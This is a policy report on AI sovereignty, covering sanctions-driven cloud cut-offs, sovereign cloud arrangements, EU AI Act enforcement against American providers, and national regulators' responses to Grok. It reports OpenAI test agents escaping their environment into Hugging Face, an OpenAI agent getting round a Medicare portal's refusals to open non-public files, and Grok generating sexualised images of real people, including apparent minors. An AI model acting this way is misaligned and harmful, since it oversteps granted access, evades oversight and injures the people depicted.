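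Worry about the act extends beyond Europe. Chatham House cites a November 2025 white paper in which the Canadian government warned that another jurisdiction's legal claims over data stored in Canada put the country's data sovereignty at risk.

If the hospital encrypts its files and keeps the keys, the company can hand over only unreadable text, and the CLOUD Act does not require the company to be able to decrypt it. This works well for an archive, but a model that summarises a patient's record has to process readable text. The hospital therefore also needs "confidential computing", hardware that keeps data hidden from the machine's operator while a program is using it.

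The CLOUD Act only lets the US government demand data, though European debate often connects it with the fear of a "kill switch". A government that wants to stop a service has to use another law, such as sanctions or export controls, and encryption does not prevent such a shutdown.

### The prosecutor's email and the Indian refinery

In the best-known European example, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, in February 2025 over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May, the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. European policymakers cited the episode as proof of how quickly an American company could switch off a service, according to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026).

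Microsoft disputes part of this account, saying that it never ceased or suspended its services to the court. It acknowledges that a sanctioned official was disconnected and says that it was in contact with the ICC throughout. This leaves open whether Microsoft disconnected Khan or the court did so to protect the rest of its service. Either way, an official in the Netherlands lost his account because of American sanctions, and the Dutch government could not prevent it. Microsoft later said that it had changed its policies, and it did not cut off four ICC judges whom the United States sanctioned in June 2025. The court nevertheless decided that year to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

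Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, lost its Microsoft services because of European sanctions. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of Nayara, which has about 8% of India's refining capacity. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft cut off its email, its Teams accounts and access to its own data. The refiner was operating lawfully in India and was not under American sanctions. It moved its email to an Indian provider and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services within two days.

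Nayara recovered its services much faster than Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026, probably because Microsoft was freer to restore service. No American order forbade Microsoft to serve Nayara, and India was a large market whose courts could act against Microsoft's local subsidiary. A dependent jurisdiction's courts may therefore help when a provider stops a service out of caution, but they are much less likely to help when the provider's home state has forbidden the service.

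The case also shows that a country outside Europe would still be exposed to foreign sanctions if it replaced an American cloud with a European one, and would be more directly exposed to EU decisions.

### What different kinds of hosting protect against

American companies now sell "sovereign" clouds to customers worried about such cases. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a survey for Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), sorts the large cloud companies' products into clouds that the company runs, clouds that a local partner runs and clouds with no outside connection. It treats ordinary remote access as the baseline.

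| Arrangement | If the US demands data | If the US forbids the service |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | The provider can normally be made to comply | Service stops at once |
| Provider runs a local data centre | Same, unless the customer alone can read the data | Service stops once the provider complies |
| Domestic operator uses the provider's technology | Good protection if the provider cannot reach the data | Service may continue until it needs updates, licences or parts |
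| Fully disconnected system | Strong protection, because the provider has no connection to it | Existing system keeps working, but ages |

A local data centre run by the provider still has advantages over remote access. It can keep working if an undersea cable breaks, and local inspectors can visit it. Amazon has gone further than most with its European Sovereign Cloud, which is physically separate from its other systems and has staff who live in the EU. But Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, and Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal protection narrower than that of a cloud owned by a European partner.

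France has two examples of the partner model. Thales, a French defence company, owns most of S3NS, which uses Google's cloud technology. Bleu, a joint venture of the French companies Orange and Capgemini, uses Microsoft's. Both designed their services to meet SecNumCloud, France's strictest cloud security standard. An American warrant served on Google should not reach S3NS's data if Google has no way to read or copy it. An export ban would be more dangerous, because it could stop Google from supplying software updates. The service would keep running at first but become less secure as attackers discovered flaws that nobody was allowed to fix.

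A disconnected system gives the most protection against both data demands and cut-offs. Customers are mostly defence and intelligence agencies. Google sells them a version of its cloud that can run its Gemini models without an internet connection. A hospital with such a system could keep summarising records through a dispute like the one in June 2026, but it would not get newer models until relations improved. Before buying, it would also need to check that the software does not stop when a licence expires.

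None of these systems protects against an attack on the building. Meinhardt and colleagues also question how disconnected some supposedly isolated systems are, and note that many European defence agencies may remain exposed because they rely heavily on American cloud companies.

### The Stanford finding and the suppliers' reply

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that sovereign products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. They also credit many of the products with keeping sensitive data in the country, and some with giving local developers their first access to advanced chips.

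Nvidia gives customers the most ownership. It sells complete "AI factories" with chips, networking and software, and the survey found public information on such projects in 25 countries. A telephone company in Ecuador can own and run one, but switching to AMD or Intel chips later would require rewriting much of its code. OpenAI sells access to its models and adapts them to local languages and uses, but customers cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems. The survey counted 18 OpenAI partnerships with countries, about half of which involve Stargate data centres.

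A provider can also drop a project for commercial reasons. By the time the survey appeared, OpenAI had shelved its Stargate project in the United Kingdom without any order from Washington, and Britain could offer land and electricity but could not make the company build.

The survey covers a selection of companies and relies on public information, so it cannot show how well each product would keep working after a cut-off. Its main point is still convincing, because the best alternative to one of these companies is usually also American.

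OpenAI argues that most countries cannot realistically build independent models and should aim for access that suits their needs. Most countries indeed cannot build frontier models, but those that rely on access could lose it. Microsoft and AWS have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and to compensate customers for data disclosed in breach of European data-protection law. Meinhardt and colleagues take these promises as an admission that American law still applies. AWS also says that since it began reporting on such disclosures in 2020, it has not given the US government any government or business customers' content stored outside the United States.

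A promise to sue would help only if a court suspended the order quickly, and in June Anthropic complied within hours. Microsoft has offered to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the right to use it. That would help more, because the partners could keep the cloud software running for some time, although they would still need engineers who understood it.

Many European companies have accepted these limits. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that Thales and Telefónica signed new agreements with Google Cloud in May 2026 for sovereign services in Germany and Spain. Siemens uses American, Chinese and European models, so suddenly losing one would do less harm, but most of its competitors could do the same without a sovereign cloud.

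### The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Anthropic. Public bodies would have to assess how sensitive their services are and choose a cloud that meets one of four levels:

| Level | Main requirement | Expected share of government data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stays in the EU | 70% |
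| 2 | Independence from foreign governments, with no foreign kill switch | 20% |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with some exceptions | 9% |
| 4 | Full control of the software supply chain, with no foreign interference | About 1% |

The shares are the Commission's estimates, as reported in Digital Magazin and in Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*. American companies already meet the first level with their European data centres, so the act would do little to protect most government data from the CLOUD Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach" for companies it covers. Even so, the Commission could recognise some non-EU providers at level 3.

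The European Parliament's two lead negotiators presented a draft report on the Cloud and AI Development Act on 11 November. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) describes their worry that companies could shop around among member states for a favourable label, so they want common standards and accredited auditors. They would also extend the assessments to critical activities at private companies in sectors such as energy, transport and health, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. A private hospital would then have to consider which level its patient-record system needs, but could use an ordinary cloud for its payroll.

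The report is not Parliament's final position. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and Mondaq gives late 2027 as the target for adoption. The draft law would not restrict who can build data centres in Europe, so American companies could supply much of the extra capacity the Commission wants. If a public hospital put its summaries at level 4, it would probably have to give up closed American models, because their developers keep control of the software. It would need a European model, or an open-weight one that its own staff could inspect and run.

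## The European Union's AI Act applied to American providers

Most European hospitals and ministries will keep using American models even if the EU's cloud proposal becomes law, so the EU also tries to govern those models as a market state. Its main instrument is the AI Act of 2024. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers, test their models, require changes and impose fines. The EU has about 450 million people and long experience of regulating foreign technology companies, so if it cannot change what an American provider does, smaller markets have little chance of doing so.

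### How the act covers a company in California

The act applies to "general-purpose" models, a wider category than frontier models. Article 2 covers any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (reproduced as amended in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An American company that sells access in France is bound even if its staff, chips and weights are all in the United States. The act generally does not cover a model offered only outside the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU and a European company builds the model into a product there anyway, the European company takes on the developer's duties.

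A provider from outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it, to whom the Commission can write instead of the provider. RGPD's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* also requires a representative who has reason to think that the provider is breaking the act to end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission may therefore learn of a breach early, but the representative cannot change the model.

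All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. They must also give information about their models to "downstream" companies that build products on them. If a French company uses an American model to build records software for a hospital in Lyon, the company is entitled to know the model's capabilities and limits. The hospital gets this information only if the software company passes it on.

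Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the act presumes such risk when training a model took more than 10^25 operations. The provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not justify it. The threshold is a tenth of the one the Biden administration wanted to use for controlling exports of model weights. The 50,000 H100s in that administration's national cap could pass the EU threshold in about six days, so it covers frontier models and many weaker ones.

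The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even if the provider publishes the model's weights.

In July 2026, the EU amended the act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, but not the duties on general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026, as planned. Under a concession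 that predates the package, providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### From a letter to a fine

The Commission would normally begin by requesting information under Article 91, which lets it ask a provider for its documentation and anything else needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of possible fines.

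If the provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. *Article 92* of the act also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access a provider may have to give. The Commission can ask for the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, including access beyond what the provider's own employees have. It can require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators try. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking their ties to any provider over at least the previous twelve months.

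On paper, this is a much stronger right to information than voluntary agreements give the UK's AI Security Institute. But a provider cannot lawfully send weights to Brussels if the US government forbids the export. Even without a general control on weights, the Commerce Department could still send an order to one company, as it did in June. The company would then have to choose between a European fine and an American prosecution, and would almost certainly obey Washington. An evaluation through the ordinary interface would show the evaluators less, but it would be harder to block legally, for the same reasons that the June order looked weak in the case of the nurse in Lyon.

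Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider comply with its basic duties, or reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also request that the provider restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments then, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

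The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it has opened formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this when there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to an infringement. An order to keep a model off the market is the closest European equivalent to the order that stopped Fable 5, though it would apply only within the EU. A provider might challenge this power in court, because the act's articles on evaluations, corrective measures and fines do not mention interim measures, and an implementing regulation is not supposed to add major powers to the act.

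The last step is a fine, which the Commission can impose for breaking the act, for failing to answer a request properly, for refusing access to a model or for ignoring a corrective measure. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of:

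€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover faces at most €600 million, while one with €100 million faces at most €15 million, or 15% of a year's sales. Because the percentage applies to the previous year's turnover, the maximum can be a much smaller share of current sales for companies that grow very fast. If the first company's turnover tripled to €60 billion in the year of the decision, its maximum fine would still be €600 million, or 1% of its current sales.

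These are maximum fines, and the Commission must set a proportionate amount. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

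American courts do not normally enforce foreign fines, but the Commission could collect from a provider's subsidiaries, bank accounts and customers' payments in Europe. The largest American companies could hardly move all of these out of its reach. A small developer with no European office would be harder to pursue. If a provider ignored a recall order, the sanction under Article 101 would be another fine.

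### Who signed the code of practice

The act's duties are general, so independent experts wrote a code of practice that turns them into specific steps. The Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to systemic-risk models. The code is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the act. Providers that sign the safety and security chapter promise, for example, to send the AI Office a report on a new model's risks around the time of its release, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days of learning of it.

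OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the companies that have signed the code, the news site Arab48 reported in October 2026. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the act and show its compliance in some other way. It also loses one advantage, because the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. Most of the leading American providers evidently preferred agreeing on a written standard in advance to arguing about vague duties later. Many of them had published safety policies before the code existed, so signing may have required less extra work than the code's length suggests.

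### The first requests and the replies

The Commission used its new powers within a month of gaining them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received letters.

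The requests covered copyright and safety. According to Mondaq, the copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The safety requests went to some of the most advanced developers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* describes the safety questions, which cover how a company stops people or other AI systems from stealing its model, what access it gives outside evaluators, whether it follows their recommendations, and how it monitors use after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they include Chinese companies.

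Mätzler's firm represents providers in the EU, so he has seen the process from their side. He says the AI Office was very cooperative before August and headed its letters "Simple request for information". Elsewhere in the act, a company can decline to answer a simple request, but under Article 101 a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined for failing to comply with a request for information.

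The letters followed an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links the requests to this and similar incidents. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the break-in under the act. The act has therefore already led an American company to report a serious incident to a European authority because the law required it.

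What the Commission did with the notice is less clear. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* quotes the Digital SME Alliance, a lobby group for small technology companies, which complained that Europe's response to the intrusion "has been silence". The Commission could not yet fine anyone. Its tone hardened in September, when a spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

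On 11 October, seven weeks after the letters went out, the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Virkkunen, its technology chief, said then that the act gave the EU enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape human control. The Commission appears to have announced no evaluation, corrective measure or fine under these powers by early December. The US Commerce Department, by comparison, cut off all European customers' access to Fable 5 in less than a day.

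The slow pace helps the people affected in some ways. A provider knows what the Commission suspects and can respond before losing anything. A downstream company can complain that a provider has broken its duties, through a European Commission channel for downstream providers (2026). If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint, it must hear the complainant before dropping the case. Legion, the American company that sued over the June order, had no comparable procedure. But the French maker of the hospital's software could not use the channel to get a withdrawn model back, because none of these duties requires a provider to keep serving Europe.

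### Changes in conduct, and products that Europe did not get

If the Brussels effect works for AI, American providers should be changing how they train and test models everywhere in order to sell them in Europe. There is some evidence of this, but it mostly concerns documents. When a provider publishes a summary of its training content for the EU, people elsewhere can read it too. The safety policies that providers file under the code generally cover the whole company, because providers don't test models for European users alone. But it is hard to attribute those policies to the EU, since several companies had made similar promises at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. No provider is known to have retrained a model, or stopped its release worldwide, because of the AI Act.

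Changes limited to Europe are easier to find, although most involve other laws. According to etailment, the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. In September Google stopped favouring its other services in its search results. The EU can evidently make an American company redesign a product. But this change followed years of litigation over Google's search results, and search pages are much easier to divide by country than AI models are.

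Companies have also responded to European law by releasing products late or withholding them:

| Product | First release elsewhere | In the EU | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Spring 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that can read images | September 2024 | No licence for people or companies based there | Regulatory uncertainty, mainly over data protection |
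| Apple's AI features on iPhones | October 2024 | April 2025 | Digital Markets Act |

None of these is a clear case of a company withholding a model because of the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, which did not apply until August 2025. The approaching duties may have contributed to Meta's decision to repeat the Llama restriction with Llama 4 in April 2025. Most of the delays ended with a release, which regulators could reasonably count as a success when the company had changed the product in the meantime. Data-protection authorities in Ireland, for instance, delayed Google's chatbot until the company had answered their questions.

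The Llama licence barred European companies from building on the models but let European consumers use products that companies elsewhere had built with them. A strict rule that prompts such a restriction can weaken the local industry that a dependent jurisdiction would need to replace foreign providers.

The EU's difficulty getting access to Mythos in 2026 was more serious, but European law did not cause it, and the AI Act gave the EU no way to obtain the model.

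### Trade threats from Washington

The US government treats many European digital rules as trade barriers and has tried to stop Europe from applying them to American companies. In February 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations that he saw as discriminatory. Bloomberg reported that in the spring, before the code of practice was finished, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to it. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries that regulate American technology companies and to limit exports of American chips to them.

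The threats became more specific in December 2025, after the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X. The US trade representative named European companies, including Mistral, that might face fees or restrictions in the United States. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital laws, from entering the country.

Tariffs now take longer to impose because the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February 2026. The president has since had to rely on other trade laws, some of which require an investigation first. The chip threat is more immediate, since the Commerce Department could impose a licence requirement on EU members as abruptly as it did on Brazil in November. Europe could respond under a 2023 law against economic coercion, which allows it to restrict foreign services, but a large majority of member states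 would have to agree, and the restrictions would affect services that European companies use.

So far the pressure has not stopped the Commission, which fined Google in July 2026 and sent its first requests for information under the AI Act in August. The Omnibus delays are weak evidence of a concession to Washington, because large European companies had also asked for a delay and the delays did not cover the duties that matter most to OpenAI or Anthropic. But requests for information place little burden on a provider, and the pressure will be much greater when the Commission has to decide whether to fine one of these companies or restrict its model.

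The June order has made it harder for Washington to call a European restriction unfair if the restriction follows months of correspondence and comes with a right of appeal. This may matter little in a trade dispute, but it would help the Commission keep the support of member states that fear American retaliation.

### Testing with few people

The Commission also needs staff who can tell whether a provider's answers are true. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written in the spring or early summer of 2026, cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has since expanded its staffing, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. It has also hired the Oxford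 computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser.

The Commission had the legal right to test the most advanced models, but in September it was still building the secure environments in which it wants to examine them, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. By then Britain's institute, which had no such right, had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. For now, a government seems to get more information from a skilled team that the companies want to work with than from a legal power without such a team. If a provider stopped cooperating, the act would give the EU an advantage, because the Commission could fine the provider and Britain could not.

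The EU's own institutions also depend on the companies it regulates. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, works with OpenAI's models. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, but the Commission would have to consider how restricting one of those models would affect the agency and every hospital and ministry with a similar arrangement.

### What a restriction would cost each side

Suppose the provider with €20 billion in turnover earns a fifth of it in the EU. Leaving would cost it €4 billion in yearly sales, nearly seven times the largest fine it could receive. It would have no reason to leave just to avoid a fine, and it should accept any change that costs less than its European profits. This is the best argument that market access gives the EU real control, and it fits the fact that most providers signed the code and kept selling.

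The calculation is less favourable to the EU when computing power is scarce, because a provider that leaves Europe can sell time on the same chips to customers elsewhere, perhaps at nearly the same price. It could then lose only a small part of the €4 billion. The memory shortage could prolong the scarcity through 2027.

How much Europe loses by withdrawing a model depends on what its users can switch to. If the Commission withdrew one American model, the Lyon hospital could move to a competitor's within days or weeks, so the threat to the first provider would be credible. But if the Commission demanded something that every leading provider resisted, such as much wider access to weights, the hospital might have to accept a noticeably weaker model. The Commission is therefore in a better position when it acts against a provider that breaks a rule most others already follow.

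Withdrawing a dangerous model from the European market, like banning it in Britain, would not keep it from attackers elsewhere. Changing the model's safeguards would protect European hospitals better, especially if the provider made the change worldwide.

The power to make commitments binding may therefore be more useful than the power to recall a model. The Commission could accept a provider's promise to fix a specific weakness, check the fix in an evaluation, and fine the provider if it broke that promise. The hospital in Lyon would keep using the model for its patients throughout. The provider would probably prefer this too, as long as the US government let it give the Commission the access needed to check.

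## National regulators and one foreign provider: the Grok images and the Medicare breach

Most countries lack the EU's AI Act and its market of 450 million people, but they have laws on pornography, privacy and hacking, and most can tell internet companies to block a website. Two incidents in 2026 showed how far these ordinary powers go against a provider based in the United States. In January, regulators on several continents confronted xAI over sexualised images of real people that its Grok model was producing. In September, Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal three months earlier.

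### The images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. People can use it on its website and app, or through an account on Musk's social network, X, where it replies in public. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users posted photographs of women and children and asked Grok to undress them or put them in sexual poses, which it often did.

The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", most of them women, and that 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger. The researchers used another AI model to judge ages, so the 2% is a rough estimate. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) puts the number of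 child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

### Who acted, and how quickly

India's IT ministry wrote to X on 2 January and gave it 72 hours to report what action it had taken. A platform that neglects its duties under Indian law can lose its protection from liability for what users post. Malaysia's communications regulator sent a notice to X on 3 January and another to xAI on 8 January. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok* (2026), the companies' replies relied largely on users reporting bad images, while the regulator thought the risk came from the system's design. The regulator blocked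 Grok on 11 January.

Indonesia had blocked Grok a day earlier, the first country to do so (The Jakarta Post, 2026). Online platforms must register with the Indonesian government, and Global Voices' *Indonesia and the politics of platform governance* (2026) describes sanctions for failing to register, from warnings to blocking. X had registered, but the same rules forbid registered platforms from carrying prohibited content. The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January and restored it later that month.

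European authorities opened investigations and left the service running. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and began a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On 26 January the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

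| Authority | Legal basis | Measure | Company's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry | Information Technology Act and its rules for platforms | 2 January: demand for a report within 72 hours | Officials said X admitted mistakes, blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted over 600 accounts | Concessions within 9 days; no block |
| Malaysia's communications regulator | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Notices on 3 and 8 January; block on 11 January | Replies on 7 and 9 January; confirmed new safeguards after the block | Access restored on 23 January, after 12 days |
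| Indonesia's communications ministry | Registration rules for online platforms | Block on 10 January | Written commitment to improve the service | Conditional access from 1 February, after 22 days |
| Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act 2023 | Investigation from 12 January | Replied on time; later made changes for UK users | No provisional decision by 14 October, after nine months |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Order to keep documents in early January; investigation from 26 January | General changes of 9 and 14 January | No outcome by 3 December, after ten months |

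California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January. On 3 February French police searched X's offices in Paris, and Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), began investigating both X and xAI.

Malaysia acted faster than Britain largely because of how each law works. The Malaysian regulator could restrict access itself as an interim measure, and The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that the regulator also hired solicitors at the time to begin legal proceedings. Ofcom must ask a court to order a block, and the court can agree only if the block is proportionate and would prevent significant harm. Ofcom can also fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, more than three times the AI Act's percentage, but it must first issue a provisional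 decision and let the company respond. Malaysians had no say in losing the service for 12 days, while X's users in Britain, who mostly used it for ordinary purposes, kept it.

Ofcom explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers images that users share with one another, but generally not an image that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, unless the image is pornographic. Ofcom could therefore investigate X for spreading the pictures, but could not investigate how the standalone Grok service created illegal ones.

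### Worldwide changes and British ones

X first changed the product on 9 January, when it limited image generation to paying users, according to Fortune (2026). Subscribers could still make the pictures. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, for any user in any country. But X blocked newly generated images of real people in bikinis or underwear only where they were illegal.

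Later changes were narrower. Ofcom said in its October update that SpaceXAI had stopped people with British IP addresses from making, viewing or sharing pornography with the standalone Grok's image tools. The company had also stopped its "companion" chatbots, including one called Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. Ofcom negotiated these changes with the company, even though it had said in February that it could not investigate illegal images made with the same service.

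So the company made some changes everywhere and others only in certain countries. Bradford's theory would predict this, because a filter is easy to vary by country and SpaceXAI did not have to retrain Grok to add one. The ICO's investigation could go beyond filters, because it covers how xAI developed Grok as well as how the company offers it.

A national filter works much better for some harms than for others. A filter on British connections protects a child in Leeds who is looking at pornography. But if a man abroad asks Grok to undress a woman in Leeds, a British filter can't block his request, though one in his own country could. He can also post the image where her friends will see it.

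An announced change may not work. After X announced its restrictions, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised pictures of people even when users said explicitly that the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

### Whether blocks, fines or publicity moved the company

X limited the tool to paying users the day before Indonesia blocked Grok, so blocking cannot explain that first change. But by 14 January, two countries had blocked Grok; Ofcom and California had opened investigations; and American senators had asked Apple and Google to remove the apps from their stores. This all happened within five days, so nobody outside the company can say which pressure mattered most.

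The blocks had a clearer effect on how the company dealt with the two governments. Before the block in Malaysia, the company had answered the country's notices with replies about user reporting. Ten days after it, representatives of X met the ministry and the regulator, and the company then confirmed that it had put the required safeguards in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). Some of those safeguards may have been ones X had already announced for everyone on 14 January. Indonesia received a written commitment, and its ministry promised to keep checking and to reimpose the ban if it found violations, Antara reports.

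Indonesia and Malaysia could block Grok without much disruption because their citizens had other chatbots and no essential service depended on it. The company could also give way without losing much, since it was restricting one feature and could keep selling the rest.

Neither Ofcom nor the Commission had fined X over the images as of their latest reported positions. The threat of a fine may have helped, but it was distant. The Commission opened its earlier DSA case against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the act.

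Publicity may have helped X as well as put pressure on it. Musk dismissed the British investigation as an excuse for censorship, and French prosecutors suspect that he encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report cited by Vergnolle. If the prosecutors are right, bad press alone would have done little to restrain X, although it made it easier for politicians elsewhere to act.

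Vergnolle's main complaint is that the DSA should have prevented the problem. The largest platforms must assess the risks of their services every year, and the EU had a legal right to information about those risks. But X did not mention Grok in any of its three reports, and in one it called child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so the Commission should rule that platforms cannot leave such products out of their risk assessments.

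Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*, the Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they protect users from such tools. Vergnolle doubts that new rules help when the Commission has not yet enforced the old ones. Her criticism of the delay is fair, but the new ban applies to the image-making tool itself, so a company cannot escape it by arguing that the tool is separate from its social network.

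None of these measures compensates the people in the images. A block doesn't help them once the images have spread, and a fine goes to the government. To be compensated, they would have to sue, possibly in a foreign country.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out online tasks by itself, was researching public spending on medicines. It came across a statistics portal for Medicare, the Australian public health insurance scheme run by the government agency Services Australia. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions and opened files that were not public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Australia's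 deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI discovered the breach in August, during a review that followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The government's systems had not detected it. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing a general Services Australia address, according to Dnews' *Για πρώτη φορά πράκτορας Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης υποκλέπτει κυβερνητικά δεδομένα* (2026). Services Australia took another five days to inform the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency responsible for cybersecurity. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show further delays and worries in Canberra.

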